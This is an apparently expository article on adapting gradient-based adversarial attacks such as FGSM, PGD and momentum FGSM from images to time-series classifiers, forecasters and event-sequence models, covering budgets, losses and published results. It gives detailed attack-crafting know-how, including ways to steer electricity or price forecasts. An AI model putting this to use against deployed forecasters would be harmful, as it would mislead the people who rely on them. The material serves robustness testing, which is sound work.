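# Adapting gradient-based adversarial attacks from images to time series and event data

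## The image attacks and the kinds of sequence data they meet

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a model's derivatives to find a small change to an input that makes the model's output wrong. Researchers developed the best-known of these attacks between 2014 and 2017 for image classifiers, where the change slightly shifts the value of each pixel. The same attacks are now used to test models of sequential data: classifiers that label a whole recording, forecasters that predict the next values of a series, and point-process models that predict when the next event will occur. Adapting the attacks takes little code because they need only numerical input and a loss with a gradient. However, the results may not mean the same thing as they did for images, because interpreting them relies on several assumptions about pixels that do not hold for sequences.

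The changed input is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The idea is older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cites adversarial examples against linear spam filters from 2004. The perturbation is the change $\delta = x' - x$, where $x$ is the clean input and $x'$ is the adversarial example.

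### Threat models and budgets

Before anyone can run a test, "small" and "wrong" need definitions. The threat model provides them by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

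What the attacker wants may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For what the attacker can change, the usual rule is a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed under a stated measure of size. For images that measure is most often the L-infinity norm,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|,$$

which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ may alter every pixel at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Two alternatives are the L2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$ and lets the attacker spend heavily on a few coordinates, and the L0 norm, which counts how many coordinates changed at all. Behind any such budget stands the premise that a change this small leaves the true answer as it was, so that a different output must be an error.

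Given a budget, Carlini and colleagues write a model's robustness as its worst-case loss, averaged over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. An attack is an attempt to get near it, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum loss the budget permits.

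The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. All four attacks described below need gradients, so in their plain form they are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can still use them through transfer, which means running the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and feeding the resulting examples to the target. Transfer can work because different models tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy's group found in 2013 that examples made on one network remained hard for others with different settings or different training data.

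Transfer is easy to confuse with adaptation, which means rewriting an image attack for sequences, because the literature uses "transfer" for both. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe earlier researchers who "transfer" FGSM to forecasting and, in the same sentence, credit them with showing the "transferability" of the examples. Here "transfer" means adaptation, which does not show whether an example made on one forecaster harms another.

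### Four update rules

The input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, and $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the model's parameters fixed, is $\nabla_x L$. The function $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ moves any coordinate more than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value to the nearest value within that budget. The sign function returns $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ for each coordinate.

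The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate with a non-zero derivative by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The size of the derivative doesn't affect how far a coordinate moves, because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, and moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move more. The method needs only one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted it to be fast because they meant to generate new examples continually during training.

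One step is a good choice only if the loss is close to linear over the whole budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step at a smaller size $\alpha$, computing a new gradient each time:

$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k,y)\big)\Big).$$

This is iterated FGSM, or the basic iterative method (BIM). The small steps let the attack follow a curved loss surface, and the clipping keeps the total change inside the budget. Kurakin and colleagues also clipped to the range 0 to 255 so that the result was still an image. They compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels. Single-step FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, but larger budgets made the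 attack little better until $\varepsilon$ passed 32, when it was just adding heavy noise. The iterated attack caused more errors than single-step FGSM at budgets below 48, and its perturbations left the picture intact.

Iterated FGSM always starts from the same point and can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, keeps the same update and changes the start:

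$$x^0 = x + u,\qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

The attacker can then run PGD several times from different random points and keep the result with the highest loss. ("Projected" refers to the return to the allowed set after each step; for an L-infinity budget, this is just the clipping.) In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two image datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and there is no particular reason to expect a forecaster's loss surface to look the same.

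Their results also indicate how much the choice of attack matters. At the same perturbation budget, one MNIST network trained to resist PGD had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

Momentum FGSM, or MI-FGSM, has a different purpose. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted examples that would transfer. They replaced the current gradient with a running sum of gradients:

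$$g^0 = 0,\qquad g^{k+1} = \mu\,g^k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^k,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^k,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{k+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of old gradients shrinks. With $\mu = 0$ the rule reduces to iterated FGSM, and with $\mu = 1$ every past gradient keeps its full weight. Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) puts the gradients of all steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary a lot during an attack. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \varepsilon/K$ for $K$ steps, so the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping.

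The case for momentum is that iterated FGSM fits its perturbation too closely to the one model it has gradients for. The numbers bear this out. Dong and colleagues made examples on the image classifier Inception v3 and tried them on that network and on two others:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) | ResNet-152 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
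| Iterated FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

The figures are success rates. The iterative attack succeeded every time against the model used to compute it, but less often than the single-step attack against other models. Adding momentum kept the 100% success rate on the original model and raised the rate on the others above that of the single-step attack. Later variants adjust the accumulated gradient further. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) describes two, one that looks ahead along the current direction (Nesterov momentum) and one that corrects for the variance of the gradient.

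### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the success of FGSM with a linear model, and the explanation matters for sequences because it turns on the number of inputs. Take a score $w\cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and let the attacker change each $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The score moves by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and full size, so the greatest possible increase is

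$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

and $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ achieves it. To push the score down, reverse the signs. That is exactly the FGSM step, which for logistic regression is therefore the best possible attack and no approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a neural network the same calculation holds approximately, with the gradient of the loss in the place of $w$.

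If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with $d$ even though no coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If each coordinate instead moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, most of the terms cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is then only $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$, which is smaller than the attack's by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

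A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a common input window for a forecaster has 96. If $\varepsilon$ and the average weight were the same for both, the attacker would move the image's score 1,568 times as far as the window's. The actual difference is smaller because networks with more inputs have smaller weights, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out. With $d$ inputs, standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of about $1/\sqrt d$, so that the signal keeps its scale from layer to layer. The attacker's effect then grows like $d/\sqrt d = \sqrt d$. The paper proves this for a broad class of feedforward networks at initialisation, and its experiments show that the dependence survives training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

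With the corrected scaling, the ratio between image and window is $\sqrt{1568}$, or about 40. A perturbation of one grey level in 255 is invisible in a photograph, but changing the output by the same first-order amount in a window of 96 values takes a perturbation of about 16% of the full range. The advantage over random noise also shrinks, from a factor of roughly 390 for the image to roughly 10 for the window.

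This is a rule of thumb. The theorem does not cover recurrent networks, and a window of 96 steps with 300 variables has 28,800 inputs, much closer to an image. Contrast also matters. The usual MNIST budget is as large as 0.3 of the range because the pixels are nearly all black or white, and a reader can still make out the digit. But the direction of the effect is clear enough to affect how one reads a test. A short single-variable series will probably need a larger budget per value than an image does, and the change may then be plain to anyone looking at the chart. If the model's output barely changes under an image-sized budget, the small number of inputs may be the whole explanation. Norms other than L-infinity need the same care. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly, allows a change of about 0.1 to each of 96 values but less than 0.003 to each of 150,528.

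### Whole series, windows and events

Sequence models take three kinds of input. The one most like an image is a complete series with a single label, such as a heartbeat recording classified as "normal" or "abnormal". It is an array of $T$ time steps by $D$ variables, and the four rules apply to it unchanged.

A forecaster works on windows. Let $v_1, \dots, v_T$ be one long series. The model receives $L$ consecutive values and predicts the next $H$:

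$$x_n = (v_n, \dots, v_{n+L-1}),\qquad y_n = (v_{n+L}, \dots, v_{n+L+H-1}).$$

The window then slides forward one step at a time, which produces $T-L-H+1$ pairs of input and target. Su and colleagues use $L = H = 96$, which they call a standard setting. They write all four image attacks for this case, replacing the image with the window and the classification loss with the forecasting error. As printed, their momentum rule takes each step using the sum from before the newest gradient is added. That sum starts at zero, so the first iteration does nothing, and the index is worth checking before copying the rule. Unlike separate images, neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, and a single observation in the middle of the series appears in 96 different inputs.

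The remaining kind is an event sequence, a list of events that each have a time $t_i$ and often a mark $c_i$, which is a type or label. Reported crimes, earthquake aftershocks and card transactions take this form. Counting events per hour would turn the list into an ordinary series but discard the exact times. A temporal point process keeps them, because it is a probability model of when events occur in continuous time. A marked temporal point process also models the marks.

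### Conditional intensity and the likelihood of events

The central quantity of a point process is the conditional intensity $\lambda(t\mid\mathcal H_t)$, the expected rate of events at time $t$ given the history $\mathcal H_t$ of all earlier events. The chance of an event in a very short interval of length $dt$ starting at $t$ is the intensity multiplied by $dt$. For example, if the intensity is 2 events per hour, the chance of an event in the next minute is about 1 in 30.

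The likelihood follows from cutting the observation period, from 0 to $T$, into such short intervals. An interval with an event contributes a factor $\lambda\,dt$. An interval without one contributes $1-\lambda\,dt$, which is almost exactly $e^{-\lambda\,dt}$. Multiplying all the factors, taking the logarithm and dropping the constant $dt$ terms gives, for events at $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

$$\log p = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\lambda(t_i\mid\mathcal H_{t_i}) \;-\; \int_0^T\lambda(t\mid\mathcal H_t)\,dt.$$

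The sum rewards high intensity at the times when events occurred, while the integral penalises high intensity at all times, including when no events occurred. For a marked process, the log-likelihood also includes $\sum_i\log m(c_i\mid\mathcal H_{t_i})$, where $m$ is the predicted probability of each event type.

The simplest example is the Poisson process with constant intensity $\lambda$. Its log-likelihood, $n\log\lambda-\lambda T$, depends on the number of events $n$ but not on their times, so an attacker who only shifts events cannot change it. If the rate varies with time but does not depend on past events, as in a non-stationary Poisson process, shifting an event changes only that event's own term in the log-likelihood.

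In a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t) + \sum_{t_i<t} g(t-t_i).$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the background rate and $g$ is the boost that an event leaves behind, often a decaying exponential. Suppose the background is 0.5 events per hour and $g(s) = 0.8\,e^{-s}$, with $s$ in hours. If one event occurs at 9.9 hours and the next at 10, the intensity at the second is $0.5 + 0.8\,e^{-0.1}\approx 1.22$. If the first event is moved back to 9.0 hours, the intensity at 10 drops to about 0.79, and the second event's term in the log-likelihood falls from 0.20 to −0.23, although its own time hasn't changed. In a model with memory, then, changing one event's time also changes the log-likelihood terms of later events, which an attacker can exploit. In a self-correcting process, each event instead makes further events less likely for a time.

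Neural point processes learn the effect of the history from data instead of fixing its form in advance. Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler (2022) describe a typical design in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process*. A recurrent network processes the gaps between events, $t_i - t_{i-1}$, in order and updates a vector $h_i$ that summarises the events up to $i$. The intensity after event $i$ is a function of $h_i$ and the time elapsed since $t_i$. In one version it is $\exp(w\tau + v\cdot h_i + b)$, where $\tau$ is the elapsed time and $w$, $v$ and $b$ are learned, so between two events the intensity can only keep rising, keep falling or stay constant. In a more flexible version, the network outputs the integral of the intensity, which is differentiated to get the intensity itself. This also makes the second term of the likelihood exact. Other models build the summary with self-attention,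 as transformers do, which relates every event directly to all earlier ones. When the network takes gaps as input, moving one event later by $\delta$ lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it by $\delta$, so the attacker has to decide whether the budget applies to times or to gaps.

### What the image setting takes for granted

NIST says image data has "the advantage of a continuous domain", in which gradient methods apply directly. It reports that attacks from continuous domains produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them unchanged to constrained data such as network traffic. Event types pose a similar problem because they are discrete, with no small step from "purchase" to "refund". Image attacks also rely on four other assumptions, which are less obvious because the formulas can still be computed when the assumptions are false.

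Image attacks assume that inputs are independent of each other. Photographs in a test set share no pixels, so an attacker can perturb each one separately. Neighbouring forecasting windows, however, share nearly all their observations. Su and colleagues point out that attacking these windows separately assigns different changes to the same observation, which cannot be revised once it has been recorded.

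Images also have a fixed valid range. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in every image, which limits the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey. Temperature, load and price have no such common limits. In their version of FGSM for event data, Khorshidi and colleagues clip to the smallest and largest values in the sequence, so the valid range differs between sequences.

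The third is that the coordinates have no required order. Brightening a pixel cannot swap it with its neighbour. Event times, however, must increase, so shifting an event by slightly more than the gap to the next one swaps the two. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* that such a swap abruptly changes the model's summary of the history, which breaks the smoothness that a gradient step relies on.

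The fourth is that the norm tracks what an observer would notice. Even for images, this is assumed for convenience. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" and defend them mainly because they are well defined. For sequences, a perturbation with a small norm can be obvious, and one with a large norm can be hard to notice. A jagged perturbation that disappears in a noisy traffic count stands out on a smooth temperature curve at the same $\varepsilon$, so some researchers use similarity measures designed for time series instead. With events, adding an hour to every time is a large perturbation by the L-infinity norm, yet it leaves every gap between events unchanged.

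## Choosing the loss the attack should raise

The four update rules all move the input in a direction that raises the loss $L$, so the kind of failure a test targets depends on $L$. Attacks on time-series classifiers can use the same loss as attacks on images. Attacks on forecasters and point-process models need a different loss, and some natural choices stop the attack from working or let it raise $L$ without making the prediction worse.

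### Classifiers

Whether its input is a photograph or a heartbeat recording, a classifier gives each class $k$ a probability $p_k$, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Raising this loss lowers the probability of the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and lowers the loss instead, using the step $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.

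An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the label that the model predicts for the clean input, because the cross-entropy loss for that label usually still has a nonzero gradient. If the model gives its top class a probability of 0.9, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. This derivative is zero only when the model is completely certain. The same substitution fails for a forecaster trained with squared error, because the error between the model's clean prediction and itself is zero, and so is its gradient.

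### Forecasters and the unknown future

According to Su and colleagues, the first attacks on forecasters replaced cross-entropy with the mean squared error over the $H$ predicted steps,

$$L = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_h - y_h)^2,$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast and $y$ the true future. Others used the mean absolute error. The gradient of the squared error is $\frac2H J^\top(\hat y - y)$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the forecast with respect to the input. Squared error therefore puts most weight on the steps where the forecast is already worst, while absolute error keeps only the sign of each step's error. With a horizon of one step, both losses give the same FGSM perturbation.

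A forecast can be wrong by any amount, whereas a class label is either right or wrong. *Fre-CW* (2025) points out that even a small perturbation can therefore affect a forecast's measured error. Forecasting has no decision boundary to cross and no natural success rate, so papers usually report the increase in error.

The bigger difficulty is that a real attacker must act before $y$ happens. A tester working with historical data has $y$, and Su and colleagues use it in their loss. That is legitimate for a worst-case test, but an attacker who knows $y$ can see in which direction the forecast is already wrong and push it further that way.

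The common substitute is the model's own forecast for the clean input, $\hat x = f(x)$. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses it, and so do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, a study of forecasters pretrained on many datasets. The attack then tries to move the forecast as far as possible from where it was. With squared error, the loss and its gradient are

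$$L(\delta) = \frac1H\,\|f(x+\delta)-\hat x\|_2^2,\qquad \nabla_\delta L = \frac2H\,J^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-\hat x\big).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket and the gradient are both zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the clean input. Iterated FGSM starts at the same point and stays there no matter how many steps it takes. Momentum FGSM divides the gradient by its own norm, which here means dividing zero by zero. Absolute error has no derivative at this point, but common software returns zero there, with the same result as for FGSM. A tester who overlooks this will record that the forecaster withstood the attack perfectly. The same problem affects any smooth measure of distance from the clean output, because such a measure is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

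PGD's random start solves the problem of the zero gradient at $\delta = 0$. For a linear forecaster that predicts one value, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the loss is the squared change in the forecast, $(w\cdot\delta)^2$, and its gradient is $2(w\cdot\delta)\,w$. Almost any non-zero start, however small, makes $w\cdot\delta$ positive or negative. A single full-size sign step with clipping then reaches $+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ if it is positive or $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ if it is negative. The first raises the forecast and the second lowers it, both by the largest possible amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

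But that tie matters when the tester compares the forecast with the true value. Suppose the clean forecast is 100, the true value is 110, and the budget allows the forecast to shift by 8. An attack that uses the true value pushes the forecast down to 92, for an error of 18. An attack that uses the clean forecast instead is equally likely to push it down or up, and pushing it up to 108 cuts the error from 10 to 2. The substitute therefore weakens the attack most when the model's ordinary errors are large compared with the shift the budget allows. Running PGD from several starts helps only if some runs push the forecast up, others push it down, and the tester scores them against the true value.

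The attacker can also choose in advance whether to push the forecast up or down. Su and colleagues describe a method by Jiao and colleagues that uses the loss $\lambda\hat y_h$, where $\lambda$ is $+1$ to raise the forecast and $-1$ to lower it. A separate classifier predicts which direction to use for each input. This loss needs no future values, and its gradient at the clean input is generally not zero, so even plain FGSM can start there.

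Zhang and colleagues run PGD for 300 steps of size 0.05 with the clean forecast as reference. Each update builds on the previous perturbation, so a reimplementation of the untargeted version must start from a non-zero perturbation.

### Steering a forecast towards a chosen target

Someone who sells electricity may gain from a demand forecast that is too high and lose from one that is too low. *INTARG* (2026) lists steering predictions and introducing systematic bias among the goals specific to forecasting. To pursue such a goal, the attacker writes down a target trajectory $y$ and lowers the distance between the forecast and $y$. Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of attack into one objective,

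$$\max_\delta\; s\cdot L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

with $s = +1$ for an untargeted attack and $s = -1$ for a targeted one. They build the target from the clean forecast:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat x_\tau + c(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ counts the forecast steps, $a$ rescales the forecast and $c(\tau)$ adds an offset that may change over time. For a clean forecast of 10, 12 and 11, their four patterns give targets such as these:

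| Pattern | Setting | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $a>0$, $c=0$ | $a=2$ | 20, 24, 22 |
| Flipping | $a<0$, $c=0$ | $a=-1$ | −10, −12, −11 |
| Drift | $a=1$, $c(\tau)=b\tau$ | $b=0.5$ | 10.5, 13, 12.5 |
| Local offset | $a=1$, $c(\tau)\neq0$ at selected steps only | +3 at step 3 | 10, 12, 14 |

Flipping reflects the forecast around zero. For a quantity that cannot be negative, such as electricity demand, a flipped target is impossible in the original units. Flipping makes more sense after standardisation, when zero is the average, or with a positive $c$ chosen to reflect the forecast around its own mean.

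Choosing such a target requires no knowledge of the future. It also avoids the zero gradient at the start of the attack, because the target already differs from the clean forecast. However, the allowed perturbations may not be able to produce it. To first order, the attacker can reach only forecasts of the form $\hat x + J\delta$. If a model's outputs are always smooth, no small $\delta$ will produce an isolated spike. This fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks came closer to targets that changed the whole trajectory than to local offsets. *Fre-CW* also pulls the forecast towards a chosen sequence, using a loss in the frequency domain.

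### Forecasters that produce samples

Some forecasting models predict a probability distribution. A typical design is autoregressive. At each step, a recurrent network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution, draws a value from it, and uses that value as input for the next step. Repeating the whole forecast many times gives a set of possible futures. The user then averages some statistic $\chi$ over these futures, such as the price on day 10 or the return by that day.

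The attacker wants the gradient of that average, $\mathbb E[\chi(y)]$, with respect to the perturbation. The average has no closed form, and the perturbation affects it by changing the distribution the model samples from. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to estimate the gradient from $S$ samples.

The score-function estimator treats the samples as fixed and asks how their probabilities change. Write $q(y\mid x+\delta)$ for the density of a future $y$. Since $\nabla q = q\,\nabla\log q$,

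$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb E[\chi(y)] = \mathbb E\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y\mid x+\delta)\big]\approx\frac1S\sum_{l=1}^{S}\chi(y^l)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y^l\mid x+\delta).$$

The reparameterisation estimator asks how each sample itself would move. It writes every draw as $y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\sigma_i$, where $\eta_i$ is standard normal noise that does not depend on the input. With the noise fixed, the whole simulated future is an ordinary differentiable function $g(\delta,\eta)$ of the perturbation, and backpropagation gives

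$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb E[\chi(y)]\approx\frac1S\sum_{l=1}^{S}\nabla_\delta\,\chi\big(g(\delta,\eta^l)\big).$$

The score-function estimator can be much noisier than reparameterisation. Suppose a one-step forecast $y$ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and $\chi(y) = y$. The derivative of the average of $\chi(y)$ with respect to the mean is exactly 1. Reparameterisation gives 1 for every sample. The score-function estimator gives $y(y-100)/25$, which also averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 20. With 50 samples, the estimate still has a standard error of 2.8, so it has the wrong sign more than a third of the time. Subtracting 100 from $\chi$ before multiplying is a standard correction that reduces the standard error to 0.2, but the formula above does not include it.

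Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both estimators with 50 samples per gradient and 1,000 iterations per attack. They minimised $\|\delta\| + c\,\phi(\mathbb E[\chi(y)],t)$ instead of taking sign steps, with $\phi$ measuring the distance from a target value $t$. They repeated the attack for a range of weights $c$ and kept the best result within the budget.

Their first dataset was daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2000. The model read 241 prices and predicted the next 10. They measured perturbations by a Euclidean norm of relative price changes, so a budget of 0.1 allows a 10% change to one price or a change of about 0.64% to each of the 241. The model's expected return determined whether to buy, sell or do neither, and the attack tried to force a chosen decision. At a budget of 0.1, reparameterisation succeeded in 16% more cases than the score function.

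They also attacked a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and sells those with the lowest. A budget of 0.016, equal to a 1.6% change in one price or 0.16% in each of 100, was enough to cause a financial loss. However, the attack computed its targets from the returns that the shares later earned, so an attacker who could not know those returns in advance would probably need a larger budget.

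The electricity experiment does not have this problem. The model read 168 hourly values of household consumption and predicted the next 24. The attacker tried to move the forecast for hour 18 to 50% above or below the model's clean forecast. With reparameterisation and a perturbation norm of 1.0, the forecast fell by at least 20% for 70% of the test inputs. The score-function attack was again weaker. At a norm of 0.8, the median change with reparameterisation was about 20% downwards and 15% upwards, well short of the 50% target.

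These results favour reparameterisation where it applies. It works directly for distributions with a location and a scale, such as the normal and the Laplace, but mixtures of distributions need more elaborate methods. The statistic must also have a useful gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list a statistic that equals 1 if the price ever reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. A tiny change to a simulated future almost never alters that value, so the reparameterisation gradient is zero, much like in the forecaster's trap, and a random start does not help. The attacker must replace the step with a smooth curve or return to the score function.

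### Two objectives for event sequences

In a point-process model, each event is both an input to later predictions and a prediction target, so lowering "the likelihood" can mean two different things.

One objective is to lower the log-likelihood of the perturbed sequence, $\log p(\mathcal H')$, where $\mathcal H'$ is the list of events after the attack. The attacker can do this by making the sequence atypical, for instance by moving events to times when the model expects few. But a model that gives an unusual sequence a low likelihood is working correctly. Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes*, tested the log-likelihood as an anomaly score on server logs and earthquake records. The score separated normal from abnormal sequences with an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.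 An attack that succeeds on this objective may therefore only produce sequences that a monitor would flag.

For some models, the log-likelihood gives the attack no gradient to follow. With a constant intensity on a fixed interval, it is $n\log\lambda - \lambda T$, which doesn't depend on the event times. Its gradient with respect to them is therefore zero everywhere, and a random start cannot help. With $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 100$, for example, any sequence of 100 events has a log-likelihood of −100, whether the events are evenly spaced or all fall in the first second. Shchur and colleagues propose a statistic that distinguishes these sequences, the sum of the squared gaps divided by the length of the interval. It is close to 2 for a typical sequence from this process, about 1 for even spacing and nearly 100 when all the events fall in the first second.

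The result depends on keeping the interval fixed. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle, 2026) follows a common benchmark convention for test scores, which takes the first event as given and leaves out the time after the last one. Under this convention, the constant-rate score before averaging over events is $(n-1)\log\lambda - \lambda(t_n-t_1)$, and an attacker can lower it by delaying the last event. Adding or deleting events causes a different problem, because the direction of the change in log-likelihood can depend on the unit of time. At 2 events per hour, $\log\lambda$ is positive, so an extra event raises the log-likelihood. If the same rate is written as 1/30 per minute, $\log\lambda$ is negative and the extra event lowers it.

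The other objective keeps the true events as the things to predict and perturbs only the history that the model sees. Chakraborty and colleagues use it for an attack that can also reorder events. Their attacker minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\log m(c_i\mid\mathcal H'_{t_i}) + \log\lambda(t_i\mid\mathcal H'_{t_i}) - \int_{s_i}^{t_i}\lambda(u\mid\mathcal H'_u)\,du\Big],$$

where $t_i$ and $c_i$ are the true time and mark, and $s_i$ is the time of the previous event in the perturbed history. This is the counterpart of raising a forecaster's error against the true future, and it has the same difficulty: a real attacker does not yet know the next event.

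The objectives can respond very differently to the same perturbation, as the earlier Hawkes process with intensity $0.5 + \sum 0.8\,e^{-(t-t_i)}$ and events at 9.9 and 10 hours shows. Suppose no more events occur before observation ends at 24 hours, and the attacker moves the second event to 12 hours. The intensity at that event falls from 1.22 to 0.60, and the sequence's log-likelihood drops by about 0.72. The prediction objective does not change, because no recorded event comes after the one that moved.

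A constant-rate model's intensity ignores the history, but its forecast of the next event still starts from the last reported one. If the rate is 2 per hour and the attacker reports that last event half an hour early, the integral of the intensity from the reported event to the true next event grows by 1, so the log-likelihood of the true next event falls by 1.

Even the prediction objective mixes two kinds of error, because it adds the terms for times and marks. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a white-box PGD attack that minimised log-likelihood on Taobao, a dataset of online shopping events. The attack cut the accuracy of mark predictions from 43.7% to 18.4%, but it improved the time predictions, reducing their average error from 0.973 to 0.708. The time error rose on their other three datasets. Mehrtens and colleagues split the log-likelihood into $\log p(t)$ for the time and $\log p(c\mid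 t)$ for the mark given the time. An attacker who wants to disrupt the time predictions can minimise $\log p(t)$ alone.

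## Deciding which changes to a series count as small

An attacker uses the loss to choose which way to change each value, within a budget that limits the size of the change. Most attacks on time series still use the same kind of budget as attacks on images. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) lists smoothness and physical plausibility among the properties that an attack on a series must take into account, but its own attack keeps a plain L-infinity budget.

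### Jagged curves and late pulses

A sign step adds a perturbation that stays flat while the gradient keeps its sign and jumps by $2\varepsilon$ when the sign flips, which puts an irregular square wave on top of the signal. A jump of two grey levels between neighbouring pixels is invisible in a photograph, but on a chart a jump of the same size changes the height of the line, and a reader following the line can notice it.

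*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows the same two arrays as line plots and as grey-scale images. The values lie between −1 and 1, and the arrays differ by a few changes of 0.1, which are much easier to see in the line plots. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) likens changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of pixels. Software can also detect adversarial changes to a series. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) cites an outlier detector that recognised FGSM and iterated FGSM examples with up to 97% accuracy.

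A small shift in time has the opposite problem: its norm can be large although few people would notice it. Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the difference between two series after stretching them in time to match as well as possible. For series $x$ and $z$ of length $T$, it fills in a table of costs,

$$C_{i,j} = (x_i - z_j)^2 + \min\{C_{i-1,j},\,C_{i,j-1},\,C_{i-1,j-1}\},$$

and the DTW distance is the last entry, $C_{T,T}$. Each route through the table from $(1,1)$ to $(T,T)$ is an alignment, a way of pairing the values of one series with those of the other. The diagonal route pairs values at the same time step and gives the squared Euclidean distance.

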